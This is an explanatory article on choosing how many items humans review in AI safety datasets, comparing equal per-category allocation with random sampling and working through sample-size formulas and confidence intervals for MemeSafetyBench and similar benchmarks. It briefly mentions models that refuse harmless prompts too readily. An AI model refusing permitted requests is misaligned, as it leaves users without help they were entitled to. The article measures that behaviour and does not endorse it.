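# Stratified sampling for human review of AI safety datasets: equal allocation per category and the sample-size formula

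## Why do people review only part of a safety dataset, and why not pick it purely at random?

A safety dataset is a collection of material for testing whether an AI model will do harm. Most of it is prompts that ask for something dangerous, hateful or illegal, but many datasets also include harmless prompts to catch models that refuse too readily. Researchers run a model on the prompts, label every response (harmful or not, refusal or not) and report the share with each label. The larger datasets hold tens of thousands of items, so software does most of the labelling and people check part of it. One way to choose that part is stratified sampling, which means dividing the items into categories and drawing some from each.

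The labels need checking because they are judgment calls. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, each a dataset with a scoring rule. It separates these from capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs a task. A safety score depends on somebody's view of what counts as harm. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is a simple proportion of passes and failures, so errors in the labels directly affect the main score.

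Sometimes reviewers check the labels on the prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used language models to produce a corpus that includes 1.8 million training prompts, some harmful and some benign, in 44 languages. They then collected 600 judgments from safety experts fluent in the relevant languages. The experts endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. A model that refuses prompts mislabeled as benign may therefore look more overcautious than it is. Reviewers also find items that are unusable. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents act under risk, annotators found four scenarios too ambiguous for them to defend any label, and the developers deleted them.

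Reviewers can also judge the model's responses. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compares six image-based safety benchmarks. One, with 3,654 items, relies on people to score the responses, while the other five use software. For *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, annotators relabelled the prompt, reasoning and final answer for 1,000 randomly chosen items.

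The most important use of human review in what follows is checking an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' responses in place of a human reviewer. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them so that their labels could be compared with GPT-4o's.

Having people review a whole dataset of short texts can be affordable, but the number of responses to review grows with every model tested. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, puts the cost of a human label at about 8.3 cents, against a tenth of a cent for a language model's. At that rate, human labels for 50,000 items would cost a little over $4,000. Lee and colleagues, however, ran 14 models in three settings on 50,430 items, producing about 2.1 million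 responses. One human label for each would cost some $176,000 at the rate for short comments, and many of these responses are whole articles or manuals, which would cost more to review.

The material is also unpleasant to read. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, limited its annotators to 50 samples a day and held daily well-being sessions. At that pace, one person would need about a thousand working days to go through 50,430 items once, compared with eight for a sample of 390.

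### Random samples and equal splits

Statisticians call the full set of items the population. For a safety dataset, this can be the prompts or a model's responses to them, and it helps to specify which. In a simple random sample, every set of items of the chosen size is equally likely to be selected, as in drawing slips of paper from a box. The method needs only a complete list of the items, and the standard formulas for sampling error apply to it directly.

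A simple random sample also tends to reproduce the proportions of the population, which is usually helpful but becomes a problem when some groups are very small. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey on high school students with part-time jobs. A simple random sample of 25,000 students from all of Canada would include only a little over 100 from Prince Edward Island, which has less than 0.5% of the country's population. That is probably too few to study the province in detail.

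The remedy is to divide the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draw a separate sample from each. In a safety dataset, the strata are usually tasks or categories of harm. The sampler has to know every item's stratum before drawing, but most safety datasets already store a category with each item.

Equal allocation takes the same number of items from every stratum, whatever its size, so a total sample of *n* across *H* strata gives *n*/*H* items per stratum. The university course notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025) recommend it mainly for comparing strata, since it aims for the same precision in each, but warn that it makes the estimate of the overall average less precise. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gives a small example of such a comparison. A human reviewer labelled 150 responses, 50 from each of the three areas in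 the title, and the automated judge's accuracy against those labels was 94% on fairness, 82% on safety and 80% on security.

### MemeSafetyBench and its 390 reviews

Lee and colleagues published MemeSafetyBench in May 2025 to test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each of its 50,430 items pairs a real internet meme with an instruction that a language model wrote for it. Of these, 46,599 are harmful, such as requests to write a scam email or a post that reveals somebody's address, and 3,831 are harmless. The items fall into 30 tasks. The largest, writing toxic comments, has 13,961 items, and the two smallest have 15 each.

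These sizes are a poor guide to how common or serious each harm is. Lee and colleagues took their memes from existing public collections, several of which other researchers had built to study offensive or hateful memes. A language model sorted each meme into a category, and a second one wrote an instruction for every task in that category. A task is large if many of the collected memes suited it and the instructions passed a check for quality and duplicates. There are only 15 requests for a guide to social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) because few memes were sorted into the private information category.

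WildGuard, an open moderation model, labelled each response as harmful or not and as a refusal or not. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled whether the response had completed the task. To validate the task-completion labels, Lee and colleagues drew 13 items from each of the 30 tasks, 390 in all, a total based on a standard sample-size formula, rounded up. They sampled equally by task because the tasks differ so much in size, and they write that this gave them a representative sample from each task and mitigated "potential biases arising from the varying task sizes". Equal sampling may not mitigate such biases in an overall figure.

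One annotator, a domain expert with at least a bachelor's degree in computer science, followed a written guide and labeled each response yes or no for whether it did what the instruction explicitly asked. Lee and colleagues then compared four candidate judges' labels with the annotator's. The agreement rate is the share of reviewed items on which the judge and the human give the same label.

| LLM judge | Agreement rate | Matching labels out of 390 |
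|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning effort) | 0.974 | 380 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.931 | 363 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.849 | 331 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.621 | 242 |

The gpt-4.1-mini model did poorly because it tended to count refusals, such as "I can't assist", as completed tasks. Lee and colleagues stayed with gpt-4o-mini for their main experiments because o4-mini, though it did better, cost nearly fourteen times as much to run.

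The human review covered only task completion. No human checked WildGuard's labels, so the 390 reviews don't support the rates of harmful responses and refusals, which are the figures most people would want from a safety benchmark. Every response in the sample also came from a single model, Qwen-2.5-VL-32B.

That second restriction probably matters a lot. By WildGuard's count, Qwen-2.5-VL-32B refused between 79% and 90% of the harmful instructions, depending on the setting, and 26 of the 30 tasks are harmful. The sample must therefore have been full of refusals, which gpt-4.1-mini misclassified. LLaVA-1.5-7B, another of the 14 models, refused fewer than 10% of the harmful instructions when it was given the meme and the instruction together. gpt-4.1-mini might have scored far better on LLaVA's responses. The score of gpt-4o-mini could well drop, since a rambling half-answer is harder to mark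 as "not completed" than a flat refusal.

### What a random draw would have picked

Suppose Lee and colleagues had instead drawn a simple random sample from the whole dataset. The formula gives a sample size of 382 before rounding by task, so each task's expected number of reviews would be 382 times its share of the dataset.

| Tasks | Items | Share of dataset | Expected reviews, random sample of 382 | Reviews, equal split of 390 |
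|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 13,961 | 27.7% | 106 | 13 |
| Toxic or hateful forum posts | 13,682 | 27.1% | 104 | 13 |
| Stories with social stereotypes | 3,600 | 7.1% | 27 | 13 |
| 16 tasks with 412 to 2,377 items each | 18,823 | 37.3% | 143 | 208 |
| 4 fraud tasks with 50 to 54 items each | 207 | 0.4% | 1.6 | 52 |
| 5 private-information tasks with 15 to 19 items each | 87 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 65 |
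| 2 copyright tasks with 32 and 38 items | 70 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 26 |

If the 382 items for review were picked purely at random, about 209 would come from the two largest tasks, which hold 55% of the items. Both tasks are in the toxic language and hate speech category, so the annotator would have spent more than half the time on one kind of content. Only about 3 items would come from the eleven tasks with fewer than 60 items each, which hold 364 items in total, compared with 143 under the equal split.

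With an expected count of 3 across eleven tasks, a random sample would on average leave eight or nine of the tasks with no reviews. A task with 15 items has roughly an 89% chance of being missed. The sample also has about a 52% chance of containing no items from the five private-information tasks. If gpt-4o-mini had a specific weakness with posts that expose private details, a random sample of this size would almost certainly fail to show it. The equal split gave human reviewers 13 of the 19 private-information items.

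A random sample is still sensible if the question is how often the judge errs over the dataset as it stands, because it allocates reviews roughly in proportion to the number of items in each category. The equal split puts 37% of its reviews on 0.7% of the items. It is also sensitive to how finely the categories are divided. Lee and colleagues split private information into five tasks, so its 87 items received 65 reviews, while the 3,600 items on social stereotypes form one task and received 13. If they had treated private information as one task, there would have been 26 tasks with 15 reviews each, so private information would have received 15 instead of 65.

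Random sampling is less of a problem when the groups are closer in size. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) tested 16 models on 195 conversations about everyday activities, such as cooking and taking medicine, in which a danger emerges only gradually. Three runs per model produced 9,360 trajectories, each the full record of one conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each trajectory for safety and helpfulness. To check the judge, Deng and colleagues drew 300 trajectories at random and audited them by hand. The judge agreed with the human assessment on 89.7% of the safety labels, 88.0% of the helpfulness labels, and both labels for 87.0% of the trajectories.

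The largest of DailySafe's ten domains, food, has 36 conversations, and the smallest, finance, has 11. The expected number of reviews, out of 300, is about 17 for finance and about 19 for each of the 16 models. The audit therefore very probably included every model, whereas the MemeSafetyBench check covered only one. Small groups are still a problem among the 42 task categories within the domains, because six categories contain a single conversation and have an expected one or two reviews each. Deng and colleagues report agreement only for the sample as a whole, not by domain or category.

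## How does the sample-size formula work?

Lee and colleagues' total of 390 comes from a formula that survey researchers have used since at least the 1960s. It gives the number of items to draw at random so that the rate in the sample will probably be close to the rate in the population. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap between the two rates and the probability of staying within it.

### Deriving the formula

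A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an LLM judge's label matches the human's, can be coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the share of yeses in the population is *p*, a randomly drawn item is a 1 with probability *p*, so its average value is also *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).

If we draw *n* items independently, the variances of the draws add up, so the number of yeses has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The sample rate is that number divided by *n*, and dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the sample rate has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the sample rate and the true rate. With *p* = 0.5 and 100 items, it is 5 percentage points.

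If *n* is reasonably large, the rates from repeated samples follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on *p*. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin of error, *E*, is therefore

*E* = *Z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the formula:

*n*₀ = *Z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

For 95% confidence, a margin of 5 points (entered as 0.05) and *p* = 0.5, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, which is why samples of 384 or 385 are common in research.

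The normal curve fits less well when the outcome is rare or nearly universal. *Determining Sample Size* (Israel, 1992), a guide for agricultural extension staff, cites the statistician Leslie Kish's advice that 30 to 200 items are enough when between 20% and 80% of them have the attribute, but that a more uneven split can require a larger sample or a full count.

### What a 95% confidence level means

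Suppose somebody drew a thousand separate samples and each time wrote down the sample rate plus or minus the margin of error. About 950 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is the share of intervals that contain the true rate over many samples, not the probability that one particular interval, already calculated, contains it. To calculate that probability, one would also have to say which rates were plausible before looking at the sample.

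People often blur this distinction. Gorostidi, Ait and colleagues (2024), in *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories*, describe the confidence level as the "degree of certainty" that the true value lies within the margin. That reading rarely causes serious problems. *TEL'M* (2024), a paper on testing language models, gives a more misleading explanation, that 95% confidence means a similar test set would produce a similar estimate 95% of the time. If "similar" means within the first sample's margin of error, a second sample of the same size would produce a similar estimate only about 83% of the time, because both samples vary.

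A confidence level also means little without a margin of error. In their main text, Lee and colleagues write that 390 examples "ensures conservative estimates at a 95% confidence level" and leave the 5-point margin to an appendix. A much smaller sample can have the same confidence level if the margin is wider. *From Code to Architecture* (2026), which tests a tool for recognising how Kotlin programs are structured, uses 95% confidence with a 10-point margin, which gives a sample of 96 repositories.

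The table gives sample sizes, rounded up, for a very large population with *p* = 0.5. *Z* is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 2.576 for 99%.

| Margin of error | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 68 | 97 | 166 |
| 5 points | 271 | 385 | 664 |
| 3 points | 752 | 1,068 | 1,844 |
| 2 points | 1,692 | 2,401 | 4,148 |
| 1 point | 6,766 | 9,604 | 16,590 |

Because the formula squares *E*, halving the margin takes four times as many reviews. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 1.7 times as many.

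### Why *p* = 0.5?

The formula requires a value for *p*, the quantity the sample is meant to estimate. The usual choice is 0.5, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there. It is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9. If the true rate is not 50%, the margin will be narrower than planned.

In a simple random sample of 390, gpt-4o-mini's 93% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, half the planned 5. If the 93% rate had been guessed correctly in advance, about 100 reviews would have been enough for a 5-point margin.

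However, the choice is cautious only in percentage points, and a few points can be a large error for a rare outcome. WildGuard flagged 1.9% of Qwen-2.5-VL-32B's responses as harmful when the model received the harmful instructions without a meme. If human reviewers found the same rate in a simple random sample of 382, the margin would be about 1.4 points, so the interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 3.3%, a sixfold range. Measuring such a rate to within half a point would take nearly 2,900 reviews. Many of the failures that matter most in safety testing are rare, so the standard 5-point margin is often too wide.

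### The finite population correction

The derivation treats the draws as independent, as if each slip of paper went back into the box before the next draw. Reviewers don't normally look at the same item twice. Every item they review leaves fewer unknown ones, and this reduces the sampling error. For a population of *N* items, the variance of the sample rate becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)

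The second fraction is the finite population correction. It is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the population, and falls to zero when *n* = *N*, since a full count has no sampling error. Solving for *n* again gives

*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*)

SAS's *Introduction to Survey Sampling and Analysis Procedures*, part of a statistics package's manual, uses the nearly identical factor 1 − *n*/*N* and says users can ignore it when the sample is a fairly small fraction of the population.

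| Items in the population | Sample for a 5-point margin | Sample for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 906 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 4,900 |
| 50,430 | 382 | 8,068 |
| 1,000,000 | 385 | 9,513 |
| Unlimited | 385 | 9,604 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. With a 5-point margin, a dataset of a million items needs only 15 more reviews than one of 10,000. With a 1-point margin, population size still affects the required sample in larger datasets, because the sample is a sizeable part of the dataset. For MemeSafetyBench, the sample would be 8,068 items, or 16% of the dataset.

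Even for an enormous population, the margin of error determines the sample size. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) estimates how many pages in a public web archive contain geographic data. Each release of the archive has billions of pages. With a margin of half a percentage point, the formula gives 38,416 documents, a hundred times the usual 384, entirely because the margin is ten times smaller.

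The finite population correction is appropriate only when the claim is limited to the items in the dataset. Someone who reviewed all 50,430 responses in MemeSafetyBench would know exactly how often the judge agreed with the reviewer on those responses, but would still be uncertain about the judge's performance on meme prompts written next month. If the claim extends to prompts like those in the dataset, the dataset is itself a sample, and the correction should be dropped. Statistics How To's *Finite Population Correction Factor FPC*, an introductory web page, also warns readers to be careful about applying corrected results to a larger population.

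Lee and colleagues' total would have been the same without the finite population correction, since 384.16 divided by 30 tasks is 12.8, which also rounds up to 13 items per task. The correction matters much more for the smallest tasks, where the annotator reviewed 13 of only 15 items and it would reduce the margin of error by more than half.

Leaving out the correction justifies the wider claim only if the dataset also resembles a random draw from the prompts the claim is about. Lee and colleagues caution that memes change quickly and that theirs may mainly reflect English-speaking internet culture, so MemeSafetyBench is at best a rough stand-in for meme prompts in general.

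### From 381.3 to 390

For MemeSafetyBench, *N* is 50,430 and the other inputs are the standard ones, so the calculation is

*n* = 384.16 / (1 + 383.16/50,430) = 381.3

The formula gives 382 reviews for the dataset as a whole. Lee and colleagues divided this by the 30 tasks to get 12.7, rounded up to 13 reviews per task, and multiplied by 30 to get 390, eight more than the formula gives.

The formula gives the size of the whole sample, which is then divided by the number of tasks. Lee and colleagues print both steps as a single equation that gives the number of samples per task, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that 13 reviews are enough to measure one task to within 5 points at 95% confidence. With 13 reviews, the margin for a single task is several times wider than that in all but the smallest tasks. The number of tasks does not affect the total. If they had sorted the same items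 into 300 equally sized tasks, the total would still have been 381.3, and the same procedure would have given two reviews per task.

The formula also assumes a simple random sample. Israel points out that a stratified design has to account for the variation within each stratum, and *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) notes that the formula applies to a single random draw and that stratified designs can use variants of it. Gorostidi and colleagues derive a variant in which the total depends partly on the share of the sample that the user assigns to each stratum. Lee and colleagues instead computed the total as if for a simple random sample of the whole dataset, then drew an equal number of items from each task.

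Researchers who want a given precision in every category have to set a margin of error for each one, then add up the resulting sample sizes. *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) does this for a dataset of code smells, which are coding habits that make software worse but aren't necessarily bugs. An automatic checker had flagged 156,151 instances of 30 types. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of each type by hand, with 80% confidence and a margin of 15 points. Even with these loose requirements, the formula gives 19 checks for a type with many instances, compared with MemeSafetyBench's 13. The researchers found that almost all the flagged instances of five types were false alarms.

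### From surveys to software

Israel attributes the basic formula to William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques*, citing the 1963 edition, and many recent papers call it "Cochran's formula". The book first appeared in 1953 and grew out of lectures at North Carolina State College, according to the preface reproduced on the *Cochran* page of MacTutor, a history of mathematics website. The third edition (1977) has chapters on proportions and on estimating sample size.

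Researchers in education and psychology often cite *Determining Sample Size for Research Activities* (Krejcie and Morgan, 1970) instead. According to its abstract, the formula first appeared in 1960 without a table for easy reference, which the article supplies. In the copy that Lehigh University provides, the table lists sample sizes of 278, 370 and 381 for populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000. These match the corrected formula to the nearest whole number, but the entry for 100,000 is 384, one more than the formula gives.

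Israel also includes a shortcut by Taro Yamane, *N*/(1 + *NE*²), which amounts to rounding *Z* up from 1.96 to 2. For MemeSafetyBench it gives a sample size of 396.9, or 13.2 per task, which rounds up to 14 per task and 420 in all. The change in *Z* would have added 30 reviews.

The formula is now common in software research, where the populations are files or whole repositories. *BuildBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on compiling open-source software, used it to set its sample size at 385 repositories. The appendix gives a corrected size of 384.14 for a pool of 6,568,809 repositories. It gives the same figure for a pool of 57,572, but the correct figure there is 381.6. The error is harmless because it adds at most three repositories.

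Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) give a more elaborate example in *LLM Code Smells*, a study of poor coding practices in programs that call language models. They built a tool to detect nine such practices and had 171,194 source files from 692 projects. Testing the tool required hand-labelled files, and they estimated that labelling all 171,194 would take well over 5,000 hours. Using the standard inputs and the finite population correction, they calculated a sample of 381 files, which they allocated to projects in proportion to size.

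For 171,194 files the formula gives 383.3, slightly more than the 381 sampled. A sample of 381 would fit a population of roughly 40,000 to 55,000. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues may have counted only the files that call a language model, since they describe their strata in those terms. The discrepancy has little practical effect. A bigger limitation is that the 381 files left out at least 311 of the 692 projects. Two of the nine practices were also so rare among the labelled files that Chenail-Larcher and colleagues could not estimate what share of real cases the tool finds.

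*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) deals with small strata more directly. Its dataset holds about 8.5 million pairs of code fragments, grouped by what the code does, and the formula gives a sample of 385 pairs. A proportional split rounded to zero for 20 small groups, so the researchers added one pair from each, for a total of 406. They then weighted each group by its share of the population when they calculated overall rates. They also note that they did a precision calculation, not a power analysis, which would show how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. MemeSafetyBench's 390 also comes from a precision calculation, so it doesn't show whether 390 items are enough to tell two competing judges apart.

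### A bound without the normal curve

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. For independent draws of any outcome between 0 and 1, the probability that the sample average misses the true average by more than *E* is at most 2 × exp(−2*nE*²). Setting this equal to α, the acceptable chance of a miss, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/α) / (2*E*²)

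With α = 0.05 and *E* = 0.05, this formula gives 737.8, which rounds up to 738 items. That is nearly twice the 385 from the normal formula, but the guarantee holds for every sample size and every true rate.

*TEL'M* mistakenly gives 738 as the sample size for a margin of 10 points. The correct number is 185, as *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) derives.

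Splitting a sample of 738 equally across MemeSafetyBench's 30 tasks would require 25 items per task after rounding up, but the five private-information tasks are too small for that. For a simple random sample of 390, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points instead of 5.

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the sample size needed, especially for rare outcomes, because it ignores the lower variance when *p* is close to 0 or 1. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) considers how many questions it would take to show that a system gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives about ten million, while the Chernoff bound, a related inequality that accounts for the rate, gives fewer than 10,000.

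Zahran, Fouda and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses in Arabic*, capped each dataset at 1,000 examples to limit the cost of testing eight language models. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they calculated that the chance of an error above 5 percentage points was at most 0.0135. They drew equal numbers from each class, such as depressed and not depressed, where they could, so the bound does not cover accuracy on the dataset's original mix. It does suit balanced accuracy, their main measure, which weights every class equally.

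### What the formula leaves out

Both methods account only for sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of items, and not for mistakes in the labels. If the judge is right and the human reviewer is wrong on 3% of items, those mistakes lower the measured agreement rate by 3 points, and reviewing 39,000 items instead of 390 would not correct this. Gorostidi and colleagues argue that this kind of error hardly arises for software repositories, because researchers can read off properties such as a repository's type without a measuring instrument. In human review of safety data, the reviewer is the measuring instrument. Lee and colleagues had only one reviewer, so their data can't show how often that person made mistakes.

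A larger sample doesn't fix biased selection. A margin of error calculated from Qwen-2.5-VL-32B's 390 responses doesn't apply to the other 13 models. Missing items can cause a similar bias. The Common Crawl study drew 39,900 documents per release instead of 38,416, partly because Gemini, the model that labelled them, sometimes marked a document as unsafe and did not process it. Extra documents keep the sample large enough, but they don't replace the kind that was skipped, which in a safety dataset may well be the most harmful.

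The formula also assumes that every item has the same chance of selection and the same weight in the result, but an equal split across categories makes items in small categories more likely to be selected. In MemeSafetyBench, an item in a task of 15 had an 87% chance of review, while a request for a toxic comment had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the 390 reviews are averaged without weighting, the 5-point margin does not apply to the whole-dataset rate, even though 390 is more than the 382 the formula gives.

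## How much does an equal split tell you about each category?

An equal split guarantees that reviewers see items from every category. It also gives large categories similar precision, since their size hardly affects the margin of error. At *p* = 0.5 and 95% confidence, 13 reviews give a margin of 26.8 percentage points in a MemeSafetyBench task of 412 items and 27.2 in the largest task, which has 13,961 items.

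That precision is low. If the judge matched the human on 7 of a task's 13 items, or 54%, the interval would run from about 27% to 81%. The margins are only roughly equal across categories because a rate near 90% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%.

The smallest tasks have narrower margins of error because of the finite population correction. With 13 items reviewed, the margin is about 10 points in a task with 15 items, 16 points in a task with 19, and 24 points in a task with 50.

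Even the 10-point margin is too wide. If the judge matched the human on 7 of the 13 items sampled from a 15-item task, the match rate for all 15 must lie between 47% (if the other two are mismatches) and 60% (if both are matches). The formula gives 44% to 64%, which includes impossible rates, because the normal curve is a poor approximation with so few items.

### Why the usual interval fails

The failure is worse when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, as good judges' agreement rates usually are. For 12 matches out of 13, the usual interval runs from 78% to 107%. For 13 out of 13, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%.

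Perfect scores are common in samples this small. A judge that is right on 93% of a large task's items will match the human on all 13 sampled items in about 39% of samples, and in each of those samples the interval misses the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 61% of the time.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the same problem in simulations with samples of 10 to 250 items. With high true rates and fewer than 50 items, the usual 95% interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 items, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%. They also argue that researchers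 should treat the sub-tasks of a large benchmark separately, since items from different sub-tasks don't behave like draws from one population. So even with 390 reviews in total, the usual interval isn't safe for a task with only 13.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the sample. It fails in the same way when all 13 items match, because every redraw also contains 13 matches. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100.

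### Wilson and exact intervals

The usual interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead tries out every possible true rate *p* and calculates the standard error from that. It keeps each *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. For 13 matches out of 13, the condition is

1 − *p* ≤ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / 13 )

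Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives 1 − *p* ≤ 3.84*p*/13, so *p* must be at least 13/16.84, or 77%. In general, for *x* matches out of *n*, the interval is

( *x* + *Z*²/2 ) / ( *n* + *Z*² ) ± *Z* / ( *n* + *Z*² ) × √( *x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *Z*²/4 )

The interval's midpoint is the rate you would get if you added about four imaginary items to the sample, half of them matches. This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly in a small sample and barely in a large one.

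The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. It excludes a possible true rate if that rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, with a probability under 2.5%. For 13 out of 13, the lower limit solves *p*¹³ = 0.025, which gives 75%.

| Matches out of 13 | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
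|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% to 100% | 77% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 12 | 78% to 107% | 67% to 99% | 64% to 100% |
| 10 | 54% to 100% | 50% to 92% | 46% to 95% |
| 7 | 27% to 81% | 29% to 77% | 25% to 81% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Anglin considers both Wilson and exact intervals reasonable. Arawjo's software also uses Wilson for a single yes-or-no rate, but it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not give an interval for MemeSafetyBench's 13 reviews per task.

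These intervals assume a large category. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (O'Neill, 2021) extends Wilson's method to finite populations. For the smallest tasks, one can also count the possible samples directly. If reviewers check 13 of a task's 15 items and find no mismatches, the judge is very likely right on at least 14 of the 15, because if there were 2 mismatches, the chance that both were among the 2 unreviewed items would be only 1 in 105.

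The same arithmetic applies when reviewers look for failures and find none. With 0 failures in 13 items, the Wilson interval for the failure rate extends to 23%. A model that fails on 5% of a large task's items has about an even chance of showing no failures in 13. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, two models made no errors in one test condition. The Wilson interval there is 0.0% to 2.1%, which corresponds to about 180 outputs. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 381 items without a failure in a single category, nearly as many as MemeSafetyBench's review covers in total.

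### A 5-point margin in every task

The table applies the formula to each MemeSafetyBench task separately, with a 5-point margin, the finite population correction and *p* = 0.5.

| Tasks | Items | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 largest tasks | 27,643 | 748 |
| Stories with social stereotypes | 3,600 | 348 |
| 16 tasks with 412 to 2,377 items each | 18,823 | 4,392 |
| 4 fraud tasks | 207 | 185 |
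| 5 private-information tasks | 87 | 87 |
| 2 copyright tasks | 70 | 65 |
| All 30 tasks | 50,430 | 5,825 |

The total is about 15 times the 390 reviews that Lee and colleagues collected, and nearly 12% of the dataset. The medium-sized tasks account for most of it. A task of 412 items needs 200 reviews, more than half the 374 that the largest task needs. In the five private-information tasks, the annotator would have to review every item. Loosening the margin to 10 points in every task would still require about 1,950 reviews.

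Even if you correctly guess in advance that the rate is 90%, Anglin's tables give about 145 reviews for a 5-point margin and 40 for a 10-point margin, both well above 13.

### When a category runs out of items

Equal allocation is impossible once the quota per category exceeds the size of the smallest category. This would have happened with MemeSafetyBench if Lee and colleagues had chosen an overall margin of 4 points instead of 5. The formula would then have given 594 reviews, or 20 per task after rounding up, but five of the tasks have only 15 to 19 items.

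The usual fix is to review every item in those categories and divide the leftover reviews among the others. Here the five tasks have 87 items in total, 13 short of their combined quota of 100, so the 13 leftover reviews go to the other 25 tasks, and some of them get 21 reviews. The reassignment may need to be repeated. With a 3-point margin, the quota is 35 and six tasks are too small. Reassigning their unused reviews raises the quota for the rest to nearly 39, but a seventh task has only 38 items.

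| Overall margin | Initial quota per task | Tasks reviewed in full | Reviews in each other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 points | 20 | 5 | 20 or 21 |
| 3 points | 35 | 7 | 38 or 39 |
| 2 points | 77 | 11 | 102 or 103 |

A category reviewed in full can still provide very little evidence about other requests of its kind. If the judge matched the human on all 15 requests for a social engineering guide, the Wilson lower limit on their agreement rate for similar requests would be about 80%, even if those 15 were a random selection. Reviewing the same responses again wouldn't raise that limit, so the developers would have to write more requests.

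### Larger quotas and broader categories

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger quota. Its dataset has 1.5 million training items for models that detect unsafe images, requests and responses. Human reviewers audited 100 images in each of 15 harm categories, along with the accompanying requests and responses. Of these 4,500 items, 94.3% were correct.

If the 100 images in a category were a random draw, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points at *p* = 0.5. For a category where 94 of 100 labels were correct, the Wilson interval would run from 88% to 97%. Each category has 300 audited items when images, requests and responses are combined, but they probably provide less information than 300 unrelated items would, because an image that is hard to interpret can lead to errors in all three labels.

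In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark with categories of equal size. It has 300 pairs of scenarios that differ in one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. Four types of fact and three settings make 12 cells of 25 pairs each. Two annotators audited 120 pairs drawn from all 12 cells. Both annotators passed 105 of them (87.5%) on all five criteria.

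Splitting those 120 pairs evenly would give 10 per cell and a margin of about 25 points in each, hardly better than MemeSafetyBench's. Combining the three settings would give 30 of the 75 pairs for each type of fact and a margin of about 14 points. The cells are equal in size, so they can be combined without reweighting.

Broader categories can also help with MemeSafetyBench. Combining the five private-information tasks gives a margin of error of about 6 points for private information as a whole, but it makes a weakness in just one task harder to see.

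### Comparing 30 categories at once

Reviewers usually want per-category results so that they can find weak spots. With 30 categories, some will look weak by chance alone. Even if each 95% interval works as intended, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 30 doesn't contain its category's true rate.

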